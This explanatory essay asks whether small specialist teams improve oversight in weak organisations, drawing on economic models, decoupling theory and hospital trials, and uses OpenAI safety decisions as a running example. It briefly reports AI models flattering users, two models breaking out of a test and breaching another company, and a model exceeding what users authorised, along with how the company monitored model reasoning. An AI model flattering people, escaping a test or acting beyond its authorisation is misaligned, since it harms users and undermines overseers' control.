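# Whether Small Specialist Teams Can Improve Oversight Inside Weak Organisations

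## The question and how an answer could be measured

Badly run organisations sometimes contain a small group that does excellent work, such as an audit unit in a corrupt ministry or a safety office in a careless company. Scholars of public administration, medicine, engineering and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI) have asked whether such a group can make the larger organisation better at checking its own conduct when nothing else about it changes. OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, has both overruled and heeded its own experts. In April 2025 it released an update to its GPT-4o model although some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. It withdrew the update within days because the model flattered users and reinforced their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the launch as "the wrong call".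 The Associated Press's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) reports that the company held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September 2026 over concerns raised by its own researchers.

The different outcome in 2026 does not show that OpenAI's experts had gained influence since 2025, because other things had also changed. In 2025 the testers had only a vague unease about a model that users had scored well. In 2026 the head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, could identify a specific fault. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports Jain's explanation that the model fell short on staying within the limits of what users had authorised. After the 2025 episode OpenAI had also promised to treat bad model behaviour as a reason to stop a launch. It was under public pressure in 2026 as well, since two of its models had broken out of a test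 that summer and breached another company, Hugging Face. Any of these could explain the different outcome. So could a cheaper delay, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) puts the wait for a replacement at nearly two months.

### Teams, hosts and two kinds of weakness

A specialist team is a small group with more skill in its subject than the larger organisation around it, called the host organisation. In an AI company, the usual example is the safety team, whose job is to find and reduce the dangers of the company's models.

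Oversight means checking an organisation's work for error, danger or abuse and getting someone to correct the faults. The definition includes correction because a team can write accurate reports for years to no effect. Developers who sign the European Union's code of practice for the most capable general-purpose AI models take on both tasks. They must identify and assess safety and security risks and also mitigate them, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

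A host can be weak because it lacks skill or will, and many hosts lack both. This distinction follows the one between bureaucratic capacity and political commitment in the Carnegie Endowment's *Beyond Magic Bullets in Governance Reform* (2014), a review of reform efforts in developing countries. A host that lacks skill fails to recognise its faults or does not know how to correct them. A specialist team can help directly by doing the checking itself or by teaching others. In a host that lacks will, managers know about the fault but leave it alone because correcting it would mean losing money, time or position. Another accurate report changes little there, so the team needs power over the decision or an ally who has it.

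Aid donors have often confused the two shortages. Many of their programmes trained officials in proper procedure because donors assumed that corruption came from ignorance. The Carnegie review finds that such programmes tended to fail outright or produce only superficial compliance. The shortages also worsen each other, since leaders who doubt that their staff can carry out a reform have less reason to attempt it.

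Outsiders often struggle to tell whether an organisation lacks skill or willingness. OpenAI's own account of its April 2025 launch suggests a lack of skill, because the company had no launch test for sycophancy and misjudged the evidence it did have. But reluctance to delay a product that users liked would have led to the same launch. One way to tell the difference is to give decision-makers a clear finding and see whether they act differently.

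### Three claims that need different evidence

Good work by a specialist team does not guarantee that the decisions it is involved in will improve, and better decisions do not guarantee that the whole institution will improve. People who praise such teams often treat all three as a single claim.

An outside expert can check whether a team does good work by re-examining a sample of its files, or an examiner can plant known errors and count how many the team finds. Neither test depends on what the host does with the results. A good reputation is weaker evidence, because colleagues may admire a team for its credentials or its manners.

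To show that a team improves decisions, an evaluation must compare them with similar decisions the team did not touch. Comparing projects sent to the team with the rest is often misleading, because managers choose which ones to send. If they send only their most troubled projects, those will turn out worse than the rest even when the team's advice is excellent, while even a useless team will look good if it receives only safe ones. Choosing at random which projects the team reviews avoids this problem. The evaluation must measure how decisions turn out as well as whether they changed, since a host may change a decision on the team's advice and make it worse.

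The claim about the whole institution is the hardest to test. The researcher has to measure results across the entire organisation, including departments the team never enters, for long enough to see how everyone else reacts. The unit of comparison is the organisation, so a hospital with ten thousand patients provides many observations about treatment but only one about how setting up a specialist team affects a hospital.

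A specialist team can be good at its work without improving the government around it. The Carnegie review reports research by the political scientist Ricardo Soares de Oliveira on Angola's state oil company, whose respected technocrats deal credibly with foreign firms while the rest of the bureaucracy is severely deficient. The company's profits fund a predatory government. The technocrats probably improve the company's commercial dealings, but the state is no better governed, and the government may be harder to dislodge.

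### From a fault to its correction

Coverage is the share of the host's risky decisions that the team gets to see. OpenAI admitted in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had concentrated its monitoring of models' reasoning on internal use of its most advanced models and on their main training runs, and had not applied it to every run in which a model used tools. It widened the monitoring after the Hugging Face breach. The monitoring took roughly a fifth of the computing power used for the activity being monitored, so a reluctant host may be tempted to save computing power by reducing coverage.

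Detection is the share of faults the team finds among the decisions it sees. The testers of April 2025 had coverage because they used the faulty model, but their detection was only partial. None of them explicitly reported sycophancy, though some worried about tone and style. Other OpenAI researchers were already studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but they had no coverage because the checks before launch did not include their work.

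Uptake is the share of the team's findings that the host acts on. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against favourable reactions from users and launched anyway, so uptake of that finding was zero. The product of coverage, detection and uptake is the share of all faults that the host acts on because of the team.

Blocking power is the right to stop or delay a decision rather than only advise on it. In 2025, OpenAI's safety tests, which mostly concerned malicious users, could block a launch, while its tests for deception served more to track progress. By 2026, the company's safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra described a "blocking alignment evaluation process" before staff could use the model internally. Alignment is the match between a model's behaviour and its makers' intentions. The monitoring rules of August 2026 go further in one respect, because OpenAI expects staff to pause the work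 if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. The rule does not establish how often staff actually pause work, and blocking power is worth little more than advice if nobody dares to use it.

A patron is the senior person or faction whose support protects the team. *The politics of state capacity and development in Africa* (Hickey, 2019) reviews research on pockets of effectiveness, which are public bodies that do their job well in states where most do not. It mentions an anti-trafficking agency in Nigeria that was created because of the personal interest of the vice-president's wife. Such protection can end when officeholders change.

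Spillover is improvement in parts of the host that the team does not run, as when other ministries copy a finance ministry's merit-based hiring. Displacement is harm to the rest of the host because others lose their best staff to the team or relax their own checks, as when an engineer skips a test because the safety office will run one anyway. Hickey reports little evidence of spillover from effective agencies and some suggestions of displacement, since these agencies may take the most qualified officials and a protected share of the budget. A study of the team alone would count those officials as a gain.

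Decoupling means keeping a unit or policy for show while decisions go on as before. Lehman Brothers, the investment bank that failed in 2008, measured its exposure to losses every day and assured its regulator in writing that its firm-wide limit was a "binding constraint", as the bank's bankruptcy examiner, Anton Valukas, told the House Financial Services Committee (2010). The bank kept exceeding its limits and, according to Courthouse News's report of the hearing, responded by raising them. In 2006 and 2007 its risk staff reported to the head of a business line, not directly to senior management. Lehman evidently had people who could measure risk, so measuring it better would not have helped much.

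### Why success and prevention are hard to measure

Researchers tend to choose teams to study because those teams succeeded. Hickey makes this criticism of most research on effective public agencies. Such studies can describe what good agencies have in common, but they cannot show whether failed agencies shared those features.

An invented example shows how badly this can mislead. Suppose there are 200 specialist teams, of which 100 defer to their superiors and 100 openly defy them. Every deferential team scores 50 for performance. Of the defiant teams, 50 score 60 and the other 50 score 40, and the hosts of the low-scoring teams close them. Both groups average 50, so defiance makes no difference to average performance. But a researcher who can visit only the surviving teams will find the defiant ones at 60 and the deferential ones at 50, and may well recommend defiance.

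Hindsight also distorts the picture. In a 2004 article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business, Jerker Denrell, a scholar of organisations who has worked on this undersampling of failure, pointed out that people call a decision visionary when it turns out well and reckless when essentially the same behaviour turns out badly. The remedy is to choose cases by a rule that does not depend on the outcome, such as including every audit unit founded in a given decade, even those that closed. Hickey's own project does this only in part. It compares countries with different political arrangements, which helps to show how the host matters, but it used expert surveys to find high-performing agencies within them.

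The other problem is that prevented harm leaves no record. A team that prevents an accident and a team that had no accident to prevent will both have a year without accidents, and a manager looking for savings can't easily tell them apart. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) makes this point in its title. The paper examines why most companies fail to benefit from proven methods of improving production, and traces the failure mainly to how a new effort interacts with the organisation around it, and hardly at all to the particular method.

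Counting the faults a team reports does not solve this. If an organisation commits 100 faults in one year and the team finds 20, 80 go unnoticed. If it commits 60 the next year and the team finds 45, only 15 go unnoticed, yet the number of reported faults has more than doubled. Someone who reads only the reports will think the organisation is getting worse.

A comparison group lets researchers estimate prevented harm as the difference between two totals, even though they can't identify the particular accidents that were prevented. This works for common harms, but rare ones produce too few events for a reliable comparison. If specialist teams cut each host's yearly chance of a disaster from one in a hundred to one in two hundred, the expected number of disasters among 50 hosts over ten years would fall from five to two and a half. Chance alone could easily produce or hide a difference that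 small.

OpenAI's two decisions illustrate both problems. The public knows about the testers' doubts in April 2025 because the launch went wrong. If users had not noticed the change, the company would have had little reason to disclose that it had set those doubts aside. OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra to the public, so nobody can say what harm, if any, the delay prevented.

### The kinds of evidence available

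Researchers can use formal models to work out when a good team should improve its host's decisions, given assumed rates of coverage, detection and uptake, but they need other evidence to estimate those rates. They have run randomised trials with hospital teams, auditors and civil servants. These trials give the cleanest comparisons, though mostly for events common enough to count and over fairly short periods. Researchers can also compare whole organisations using statistics on tax agencies, banks and aid projects, but an organisation that sets up a strong team, or gives it power, may already have been better run than its peers.

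Case studies can trace how a team won or lost a patron, but the cases are usually chosen because the team succeeded. Accident investigations have the opposite bias because they begin only after a failure, though investigators can often obtain internal messages and sworn testimony that no other researcher would see. In interviews, staff can describe what they found and how managers responded, but they are poorly placed to know what would have happened if they hadn't been there. The public record of AI companies is the most current source and the one the companies control most.

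*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 empirical studies of how practitioners try to make AI systems fair, safe and accountable. Of these, 106 used interviews, with 27 participants on average, and two ran controlled experiments. The review concludes that the work has become more professional while support from employers remains uneven. The studies provide good evidence about working conditions and some about uptake, but very little about whether AI companies' decisions improved. The best available comparisons on that question come from hospitals, public agencies and banks, whose work moves more slowly than an AI company's and whose failures are easier to count.

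## Models of when a good team improves a poor organisation's decisions

How much a skilled team can improve a weak organisation depends on how the team's work combines with everyone else's. If one bad part can ruin the whole product, excellent work on another part adds little. A team that can catch other people's mistakes may add a great deal, provided the organisation acts on what the team finds. Economists and sociologists have built models of both arrangements, and of why an organisation might ignore good advice.

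### One strong link among weak ones

Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, treats production as a series of tasks, a mistake in any of which can wreck the result. The name comes from the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded after cold weather made its O-ring seals malfunction. Kremer gives each worker a quality q, the share of the product's full value that survives on average when that worker does the task. A q of 0.95 could describe someone who does the job perfectly 95 times in 100 and ruins the product the other five. Leaving aside capital and scale, expected output is all the qualities multiplied together:

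output = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

If each of ten tasks has a q of 0.8, output is 0.8 multiplied by itself across the ten tasks, or 0.107, about a tenth of the product's full value. Putting a specialist with a q of 0.99 on one task raises output only to 0.133. If the other nine tasks were at 0.95, the same appointment would raise output from 0.504 to 0.624, a gain almost five times as large.

Kremer concludes that firms with good workers will pay the most for another good worker, so skilled people end up working together. By this reasoning, a weak organisation will struggle to recruit and keep a specialist team. But the prediction depends on people going where the pay is highest, and some specialists choose a troubled employer because they think they are needed there.

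The outlook is better when the host is weak at only one task. Kremer calculates that halving the quality of two tasks cuts production by 75 percent, and improving a task raises production in the same proportion. If a host has nine tasks with a quality of 0.95 and one with a quality of 0.2, its output is 0.126. A specialist who raises the weak task to 0.99 increases output to 0.624. The task's position also matters when work passes through stages. Kremer's model puts the best workers at the end, where a mistake destroys the most finished work. Rembrandt's assistants, for example, prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure, and Rembrandt added the face and hands if their work was acceptable.

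A team surrounded by unreliable colleagues can also try to do without them. McDonald's could neither buy good enough beef in Russia nor import it, so it arranged its own production. A safety team that collects its own data and builds its own tests does much the same. Kremer warns that firms that take on more of the production chain are exposed to breakdowns anywhere along it.

Kremer supports the model with broad facts, such as huge productivity gaps between countries and the higher pay of secretaries at investment banks than at retail banks, but concedes that each may have other causes. The model has a more basic limit when applied to oversight, because its workers affect only their own tasks, while a reviewer's job is to find mistakes in other people's work.

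### The team as a second check

Suppose a host makes F faulty decisions in a year. Its ordinary reviewers, such as line managers and colleagues, catch and correct a share r of them, so F(1 − r) get past. With coverage c, detection d and uptake a, the specialist team removes a share cda of what the ordinary reviewers missed:

faults that escape = F(1 − r)(1 − cda)

The table works this out for a host with 20 faulty decisions a year.

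| Situation | r | c | d | a | Faults that escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No specialist team | 0.5 | – | – | – | 10 |
| Team sees everything and the host always acts | 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 2 |
| Team sees 30 percent of decisions | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1 | 7.6 |
| Host also ignores half the findings | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 8.8 |
| Ordinary reviewers also relax | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 10.56 |

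The team finds 80 percent of the faults put in front of it in every row where it appears. The host in the fourth row gains little by hiring better specialists, because even perfect detection would only reduce escapes from 8.8 to 8.5. Doubling either coverage or uptake would reduce them to 7.6.

In the last row the host is worse off than if it had never set up the team. The break-even point is an r of about 0.43, so the team's whole benefit disappears if the ordinary reviewers' catch rate falls by seven percentage points. This risk is much smaller with a strong team. With full coverage and uptake, only four faults would escape even if the ordinary reviewers stopped work altogether, compared with the original ten. In general, relaxation by the ordinary reviewers can make the host worse off only if cda is smaller than the original r, that is, if the team alone would do worse than the ordinary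 reviewers did.

The formula treats all faults as equally harmful and equally likely to reach the team. Real hosts may send the team their routine decisions and withhold the sensitive ones, or correct only the faults that are easy to fix. A host could then act on nine in ten findings and still leave most of the danger in place. The formula also leaves out false alarms, which take up the host's time and may make it less willing to listen.

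### Shared blind spots and relaxed colleagues

Multiplying the two terms assumes that the team is just as likely to find a fault the ordinary reviewers missed as one they caught. Often it won't be, because both groups may have read the same documents or trusted the same test. With full coverage and uptake, the team misses four of the 20 faults. All four escape if the ordinary reviewers miss them too, which is twice the number the formula gives, and none escape if the ordinary reviewers catch them. The team's overall detection rate is 0.8 in both cases, so a test with planted errors would not distinguish them.

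In engineering, a common-mode failure is one in which a single cause defeats several safeguards at once. *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), a note by the design scholar Don Norman, gives the example of a DC-10 airliner that lost all three of its hydraulic lines together. The spare lines protected only against faults that would affect one line at a time.

Norman was commenting on work by the political scientist Scott Sagan. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites. Sagan (2004) warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that extra guards could increase the danger they were meant to reduce. One reason is common-mode error, since each new guard might secretly be working for the attackers. Guards may also shirk because they expect a colleague to cope, and the site's managers may overcompensate, taking more risks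 because they feel protected. In the escape formula, shirking lowers r and overcompensation raises F. For the weak team in the table's fourth row, a rise in faulty decisions from 20 to 23 would cancel the benefit.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepted that guards affect one another's performance but showed that the value of adding guards depends heavily on the assumed size of the effect. In Sagan's illustration of shirking, a lone guard is 75 percent effective, and each extra guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Combined effectiveness rises to 84 percent with two guards, falls to 56 percent with five and reaches zero with six. Bunn instead assumed that each extra guard reduces the others' effectiveness by 15 percent of its current level. Combined effectiveness then peaks at about 92 percent with five guards and declines slowly.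 If the reduction is only 5 percent, combined effectiveness climbs to nearly 100 percent and stays there for any plausible number of guards.

Nobody had published data on which curve was right. Bunn thought the collapse at six implausible, because so many sites employ large guard forces, and suggested collecting data from the mock attacks that American nuclear facilities already staged. The weakness of these exercises is that guards who know a test is under way are unlikely to shirk. Bunn also argued that adding guards could help. Guards who expect to be outgunned may run, while a larger force may stand and fight, and a site with more people can require two to be present for any critical task.

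Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a generic security system and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms. In the simulation, common-mode error could make extra guards counterproductive, and shirking made that worse. Such a simulation can test whether the reasoning is consistent, but it can't show how much real guards shirk. Sagan's case also concerned people doing the same job. A specialist team with different training should share fewer blind spots with the ordinary reviewers than guards share with each other, although its reputation may give those reviewers more reason to shirk.

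### Who really decides

Uptake depends partly on who controls the decision, which may not be the person with the right to make it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the outcome. In its model, a boss and a subordinate investigate possible projects that seem identical at first. Investigating takes effort, and the boss learns what the projects are worth with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. The boss chooses their own preferred project if informed, and otherwise approves whatever an informed subordinate proposes, because a blind choice could turn out worse. The subordinate therefore effectively makes the decision with probability (1 − E)e.

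A better-informed boss also discourages the subordinate from investigating. The subordinate works until the marginal cost of effort equals (1 − E)b, where E is the probability that the boss finds the answer and b is the subordinate's private benefit from getting the preferred project. If b is 1 and effort costs e²/2, then e, the probability that the subordinate finds the answer, equals 1 − E. If the boss finds the answer 20 percent of the time, the subordinate finds it 80 percent of the time and settles 64 percent of decisions. If the boss finds it 60 percent of the time, those figures fall to 40 and 16 percent. A team that expects to be overruled therefore investigates less and has less to offer when the boss needs advice.

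Overloaded and hurried bosses investigate less, which gives real authority to whoever makes the proposal. In the model, subordinates propose actions, and an uninformed boss who receives no proposal does nothing. In a company preparing a launch, the product division usually makes the proposal and the safety team argues for waiting, so a deadline could strengthen the product division at the safety team's expense.

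Aghion and Tirole also find that, leaving aside the effect on effort, a boss is more likely to give up formal authority over decisions that matter little to the boss, or on which the boss trusts the subordinate to choose well. By the same logic, a host whose aims differ from its safety team's would let the team block decisions that matter little to the host and keep control of those that matter a lot. Under an intermediate arrangement, the subordinate can go ahead, but the boss can reverse the decision by accepting some loss, and does so only when the stakes exceed that loss. A company could imitate this by requiring its chief executive to justify any override to the board.

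The subordinate may also withhold information. In the model, telling the boss what to look for makes it easier for the boss to investigate and then overrule the subordinate. A subordinate whose aims are close to the boss's will share the information anyway, but if their aims differ widely, the subordinate does better by keeping quiet. So a host organisation at odds with its specialists may hear less from them, and specialists who seem to have missed a problem may have noticed it and kept quiet out of caution.

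The model fits judgements about unfamiliar risks better than checks against a known rule. Aghion and Tirole contrast it with models of monitoring, in which both sides know in advance what counts as wrong, as with embezzlement or tax evasion, and closer scrutiny from above simply makes people behave better. Much of an oversight team's work is checking against known rules, and the loss of initiative should matter less there.

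### Advice from someone who wants something different

A boss with time to listen may still discount what the team reports. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, model an informed adviser who sends a message to a decision-maker with somewhat different aims. The message itself does not affect either side's payoff, and the decision-maker cannot check it. In equilibrium, when neither side can gain by changing its approach, the adviser in effect reports only the range in which the truth lies. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, corrected mistakes in the proof, leaving the theorem intact.

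Suppose the danger of a launch is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The host wants its precautions to match the danger, the team always wants 0.1 more than that, and each side's loss is proportional to the square of the gap between the actual precautions and the level it wants. If the host believed exact figures, the team would add 0.1 to every report. The host would learn to subtract it, and the team would add more. The most informative reporting that can last has two grades, "low" for dangers below 0.3 and "high" for those above. The host sets its precautions at the average of the reported range, 0.15 or 0.65. When the danger is exactly 0.3, the team wants precautions of 0.4, which is equally far from both levels, so it gains nothing by misreporting. When the danger is 0.2, the team wants 0.3, which is closer to the 0.15 it gets by reporting "low" than to the 0.65 it would get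 by reporting "high".

If the gap between the two sides shrinks to 0.02, up to five grades become possible. Once it reaches 0.25, the host learns nothing from the team. A host can therefore reasonably ignore a detailed and accurate warning, because it cannot separate the warning from the team's usual preference for caution. More skill would not help, since the team in the example already knows the danger exactly.

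These results assume that the team can say anything without penalty and that the host cannot check it. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts this approach with models of verifiable disclosure, in which experts can withhold information but cannot lie. In that setting, a cautious team will show all the proof of danger it has, so the host can reasonably be reassured if it shows none. Real teams fall somewhere between the two. They can often demonstrate a fault by repeating a failed test, but how much harm it will do remains a matter of opinion. OpenAI's specific finding of 2026 was closer to proof than its testers' unease of 2025. Teams also advise the same people repeatedly, and one that exaggerates today may not be believed next year, so it has a reason to be honest that it would not have in a single exchange.

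### When silence pays better than reporting

In the models so far, the team wants its findings to affect decisions. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (a 1985 working paper, published as an article in 1986), Tirole considers an owner who hires a supervisor to observe a worker, when the supervisor may side with the worker. The supervisor sometimes obtains hard evidence about the worker and can hide it but cannot invent it. If the evidence would hurt the worker, the two can agree to suppress it and share the gain. Tirole argues that such coalitions can greatly reduce both the effort put into supervision and the information passed up the hierarchy.

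The remedy is to make reporting worth more to the checker than silence. If hiding a fault is worth 100 to a project's staff, and they can pass all of that value to the checker, the reward for reporting must be at least 100. It can be smaller if some of the value is lost in the transfer. Inside an organisation people usually offer favours rather than money, and the project might give up 100 to provide a promotion worth only 60 to the checker. Specialists who depend on the project's manager for their bonus or next posting have an incentive to stay silent. Field experiments on who pays auditors have addressed this problem directly.

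A supervisor can also take a payment in advance to stop monitoring. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) add this kind of collusion to Tirole's model in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*. They find that the owner can safely ignore it under some conditions, which involve cheap and productive supervision. Outsiders would struggle to detect such a deal, because the team's files would contain fewer findings but no suppressed ones.

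Economists disagree about whether tighter rules are the best way to prevent collusion. A checker with no discretion has fewer favours to sell, but *Preventing Collusion Through Discretion* (1996), a London School of Economics paper, argues that giving the middle layers of an organisation more discretion can prevent collusion between managers and workers and raise productivity. The argument applies only when collusion harms the organisation as a whole and the parties have different information.

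Tirole's model assumes that checkers are willing to make secret bargains with the people they check, and that both sides will keep them. Specialists with strong professional standards may refuse, while others may stay silent out of friendship without anyone paying them. The model also assumes that the owner wants to know the truth and lacks only the means to get it. This is a more serious problem for weak organisations, because if the people at the top also profit from the fault, nobody in the organisation has a reason to reward checkers for reporting it.

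### Units that exist for their appearance

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, give a sociological account of why an organisation would employ experts it doesn't intend to heed. They argue that laws, courts, professions and public opinion determine what a proper organisation should contain. Organisations that comply by adding a unit gain money, legitimacy and a better chance of survival, whether or not the unit works. Meyer and Rowan mention safety and pollution among the issues that lead organisations to create such units. Because outside demands may conflict with each other and with daily work, the organisation keeps its formal structure separate from what its staff do, a practice called decoupling.

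Meyer and Rowan argue that organisations avoid inspecting themselves closely in order to maintain that separation. They keep their goals vague and measure activities instead of results, so hospitals report the number of patients treated and ignore cure rates. Managers delegate to professionals and assume everyone is acting in good faith. Outside bodies often cooperate by accepting credentials at face value. On this theory, even a specialist team with excellent staff and a generous budget can have coverage or uptake close to zero. A respected team might suit such an organisation especially well because its members' reputations would reassure outsiders.

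The theory predicts the most decoupling where outsiders demand a unit but cannot easily judge the organisation's output. Meyer and Rowan give schools, research units and government bureaucracies as examples, and expect less decoupling where customers can inspect what they buy. They add that an organisation's output can become easier or harder to judge as people redefine what it produces. A safety team's output, prevented accidents, would be hard to judge both before and after such a change.

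Meyer and Rowan supported their argument with examples and did not measure how common decoupling is. The idea is also easy to apply too widely. A unit may have little influence because it was created for show, because it lost an honest argument, or because its host lacked the skill to use its advice. To tell these apart, a researcher would need to know what the founders wanted and which findings the host rejected. A decoupled team can still be useful. Meyer and Rowan observe that committed staff often work things out informally, so a specialist whose official reports go unread may get a dangerous decision changed with a telephone call.

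## Hospital trials of specialist teams

Hospitals have tried using the same medical expertise in two ways. Some specialists run their own ward, where they examine patients, decide on treatment and carry it out. Others visit patients on wards run by other doctors and leave recommendations, which those doctors may follow or ignore. Only the specialists who run a ward have formal authority in Aghion and Tirole's sense. Researchers have often randomly assigned patients to these arrangements and measured important outcomes, such as deaths and moves to nursing homes.

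### Geriatric wards and visiting geriatricians

In a comprehensive geriatric assessment, doctors, nurses, therapists and social workers examine a frail older patient's medical, mental and practical problems and agree on a plan for treatment and follow-up. On a geriatric ward the same people carry out the plan, but a visiting team has to pass it on to the staff treating the patient. *Effectiveness of a randomized intervention by a geriatric team*, for example, describes a trial in which the team advised the treating physician on medicines, delirium, falls, nutrition and exercise.

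*Comprehensive geriatric assessment* (Stuck, Siu and colleagues, 1993) pooled 28 controlled trials in which 4,959 people received some form of assessment and 4,912 did not. The odds of living at home at follow-up were 1.68 times the comparison group's for patients treated in geriatric units, and 1.20 times for people assessed in their own homes. Visiting teams in hospitals had no detectable effect on where patients lived or how long they survived, though their patients did better on tests of mental function. Programmes of all types were more likely to work if they controlled the medical recommendations and kept seeing patients for a long time after discharge.

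The finding about control is less certain than the results of the trials it draws on. Researchers randomly chose which patients entered each programme, but not which programmes had control. The programmes with control may also have had more staff or chosen their patients more carefully.

A larger review by Cochrane, an international network that pools medical trials, covered 29 randomised trials with 13,766 patients (*Comprehensive geriatric assessment for older adults admitted to hospital*, 2017). Of every 1,000 patients who received the assessment, about 595 were alive and at home 3 to 12 months later, compared with 561 under usual care. Nursing homes admitted 151 of every 1,000 assessed patients, compared with 186 under usual care. Death rates did not differ between the two groups.

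Most of these trials tested wards. In the 12 ward trials that recorded whether patients were living at home at the end of follow-up, patients were 7 percent more likely to be at home than the comparison group. In the four trials of visiting teams, patients were 3 percent less likely to be living at home, with a 95 percent confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) from 12 percent less likely to 7 percent more likely. Cochrane did not conclude that wards were better, because the team trials had only 1,094 patients in total and the difference between wards and teams fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

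Cameron and Kurrle were less cautious. In a *BMC Medicine* commentary on a review of consultation teams, they called the ward model established and the team model largely unproven, and advised hospitals to send older patients with complex problems to wards. The review pooled 12 controlled studies with 4,546 patients and found no effect on patients' ability to look after themselves, readmissions or length of stay. Deaths were about a third lower six months after discharge, but this advantage was gone by twelve months, when more studies contributed data.

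Three of the 12 studies recorded whether ward doctors followed the teams' advice, and the doctors disregarded between 23 and 33 percent of it. The review suggested that this lack of control might explain the teams' poor results, but the doctors followed around 70 percent of the advice, which seems too much to explain a complete failure. If the advice was as good as the care on a geriatric ward, and the ignored part was no more important than the rest, the teams should have raised the chance of living at home by about 5 percent, compared with 7 percent for the wards. The confidence interval from the four team trials includes both 5 percent and zero, so these trials cannot distinguish a team that achieves most of a ward's benefit from one that achieves none.

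Random assignment of patients within one hospital can also hide a team's benefits. In one American trial, 56 percent of the patients assigned to geriatric assessment received it, but so did 49 percent of the comparison group. Cochrane left that trial out of its pooled figures. A visiting team that taught ward doctors to treat older people better would also help the comparison patients, and the smaller difference between the groups would make the team look less effective than it was.

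### The same stroke specialists with and without a ward

In a trial in a suburban district of south-east England, Kalra, Evans and colleagues randomly assigned 457 patients to three kinds of care within 72 hours of a stroke (*Alternative strategies for stroke care*, 2000). The first group went to a stroke unit, where specialists provided care around the clock. The second went to general wards, where a visiting stroke team assessed them and advised the nurses and therapists. The third stayed at home under the care of a family doctor and a stroke specialist, with up to three months of support. The table gives the results after a year, with costs from a fuller account of the trial, *A randomised controlled comparison of alternative strategies in stroke care* (Kalra, Evans and colleagues, 2005).

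| Type of care | Dead or in institutional care | Alive without severe disability | Cost per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke unit | 14% | 85% | £11,450 |
| General ward with visiting stroke team | 30% | 66% | £9,527 |
| Specialist care at home | 24% | 71% | £6,840 |

For roughly every six patients treated, the stroke unit prevented one more death or move to an institution than the visiting team did. Most of the difference was in deaths, at 9 percent for the unit and 23 percent for the general wards. The unit cost more per patient, partly because more of its patients survived and needed care, but it cost less for each day a patient was alive (£38 against £51). Kalra and colleagues said they could not recommend treating stroke patients on general wards, even with a specialist team's support.

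The trial had no group of patients treated on general wards without the team. It therefore provides strong evidence that team control worked better than team advice, but no evidence on whether advice worked better than leaving the ward staff alone. The trial also excluded people with the most severe strokes.

*Can differences in management processes explain different outcomes* (Evans, Perez and colleagues, 2001) compared the care of the 304 patients in the two hospital groups to find out why their outcomes differed. Observers recorded this care daily for the first week and weekly for the next three months. Compared with the other group, patients on the stroke unit had 14 times the odds of early feeding, six times the odds of receiving measures to keep food and fluid out of their lungs, and about twice the odds of receiving oxygen and of being monitored frequently. They also had fewer complications,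 such as chest infections and dehydration. None of these measures requires rare skill, and the visiting team's advice covered acute care.

Coverage was complete in this trial, since the team's job was to assess every patient in its group. The failure came later, in carrying out the team's advice. The ward nurses may have disagreed with it, or they may have agreed but had too many other patients to feed. The observers' records don't show which explanation is right, and knowing which ward each patient was on may have biased the observers. If the nurses were short of time, giving the visiting team more authority would have achieved little without more nurses. The specialists on the stroke unit had their own staff to do the work, as well as blocking power.

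Other trials leave the size of the gap between stroke wards and visiting teams in doubt. Cochrane's *Organised inpatient (stroke unit) care*, published in 2020, reviewed 29 trials with 5,902 patients. For every 100 patients who received organised stroke care of any kind, two more survived and six more were living at home about a year later. In direct comparisons with general wards, stroke wards reduced the odds of a poor outcome by 22 percent and visiting teams by 20 percent. But the figure for stroke wards came from 15 trials, while the figure for visiting teams came from only two, with 438 patients. The confidence interval for visiting teams ran from a 48 percent reduction to a 22 percent increase.

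Cochrane then combined these results with the trials that compared one kind of stroke care with another. The combined estimates were further apart, at a 26 percent reduction for stroke wards and 12 percent for visiting teams, and the interval for teams still included no effect. The case that visiting stroke teams achieve far less than stroke wards therefore depends heavily on the English trial. An Australian comparison reported in *Economic evidence on integrated care for stroke patients* gives it some support. The visiting team there cost more than either a stroke unit or ordinary care and produced no additional health gain.

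In Cochrane's analysis, wards that treated stroke alongside other disabling conditions also had 30 percent lower odds of a poor outcome than general wards. An organised ward may therefore matter more than narrow expertise in stroke.

### Emergency teams that wait for a call

Patients on general wards often deteriorate for hours before their hearts stop. A medical emergency team is a group of staff trained in critical care who come to the bedside when a patient's breathing, pulse or other signs cross a set threshold. Ward staff have to notice the change and call the team.

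Hillman, Chen and Cretikos (2005), in *Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system*, reported the MERIT trial, which randomised whole hospitals instead of patients. Twelve Australian hospitals introduced a team and 11 carried on as before. Over six months the researchers counted cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care. There were 5.31 such events per 1,000 admissions in the hospitals with teams and 5.86 in the others, a difference that chance could easily have produced.

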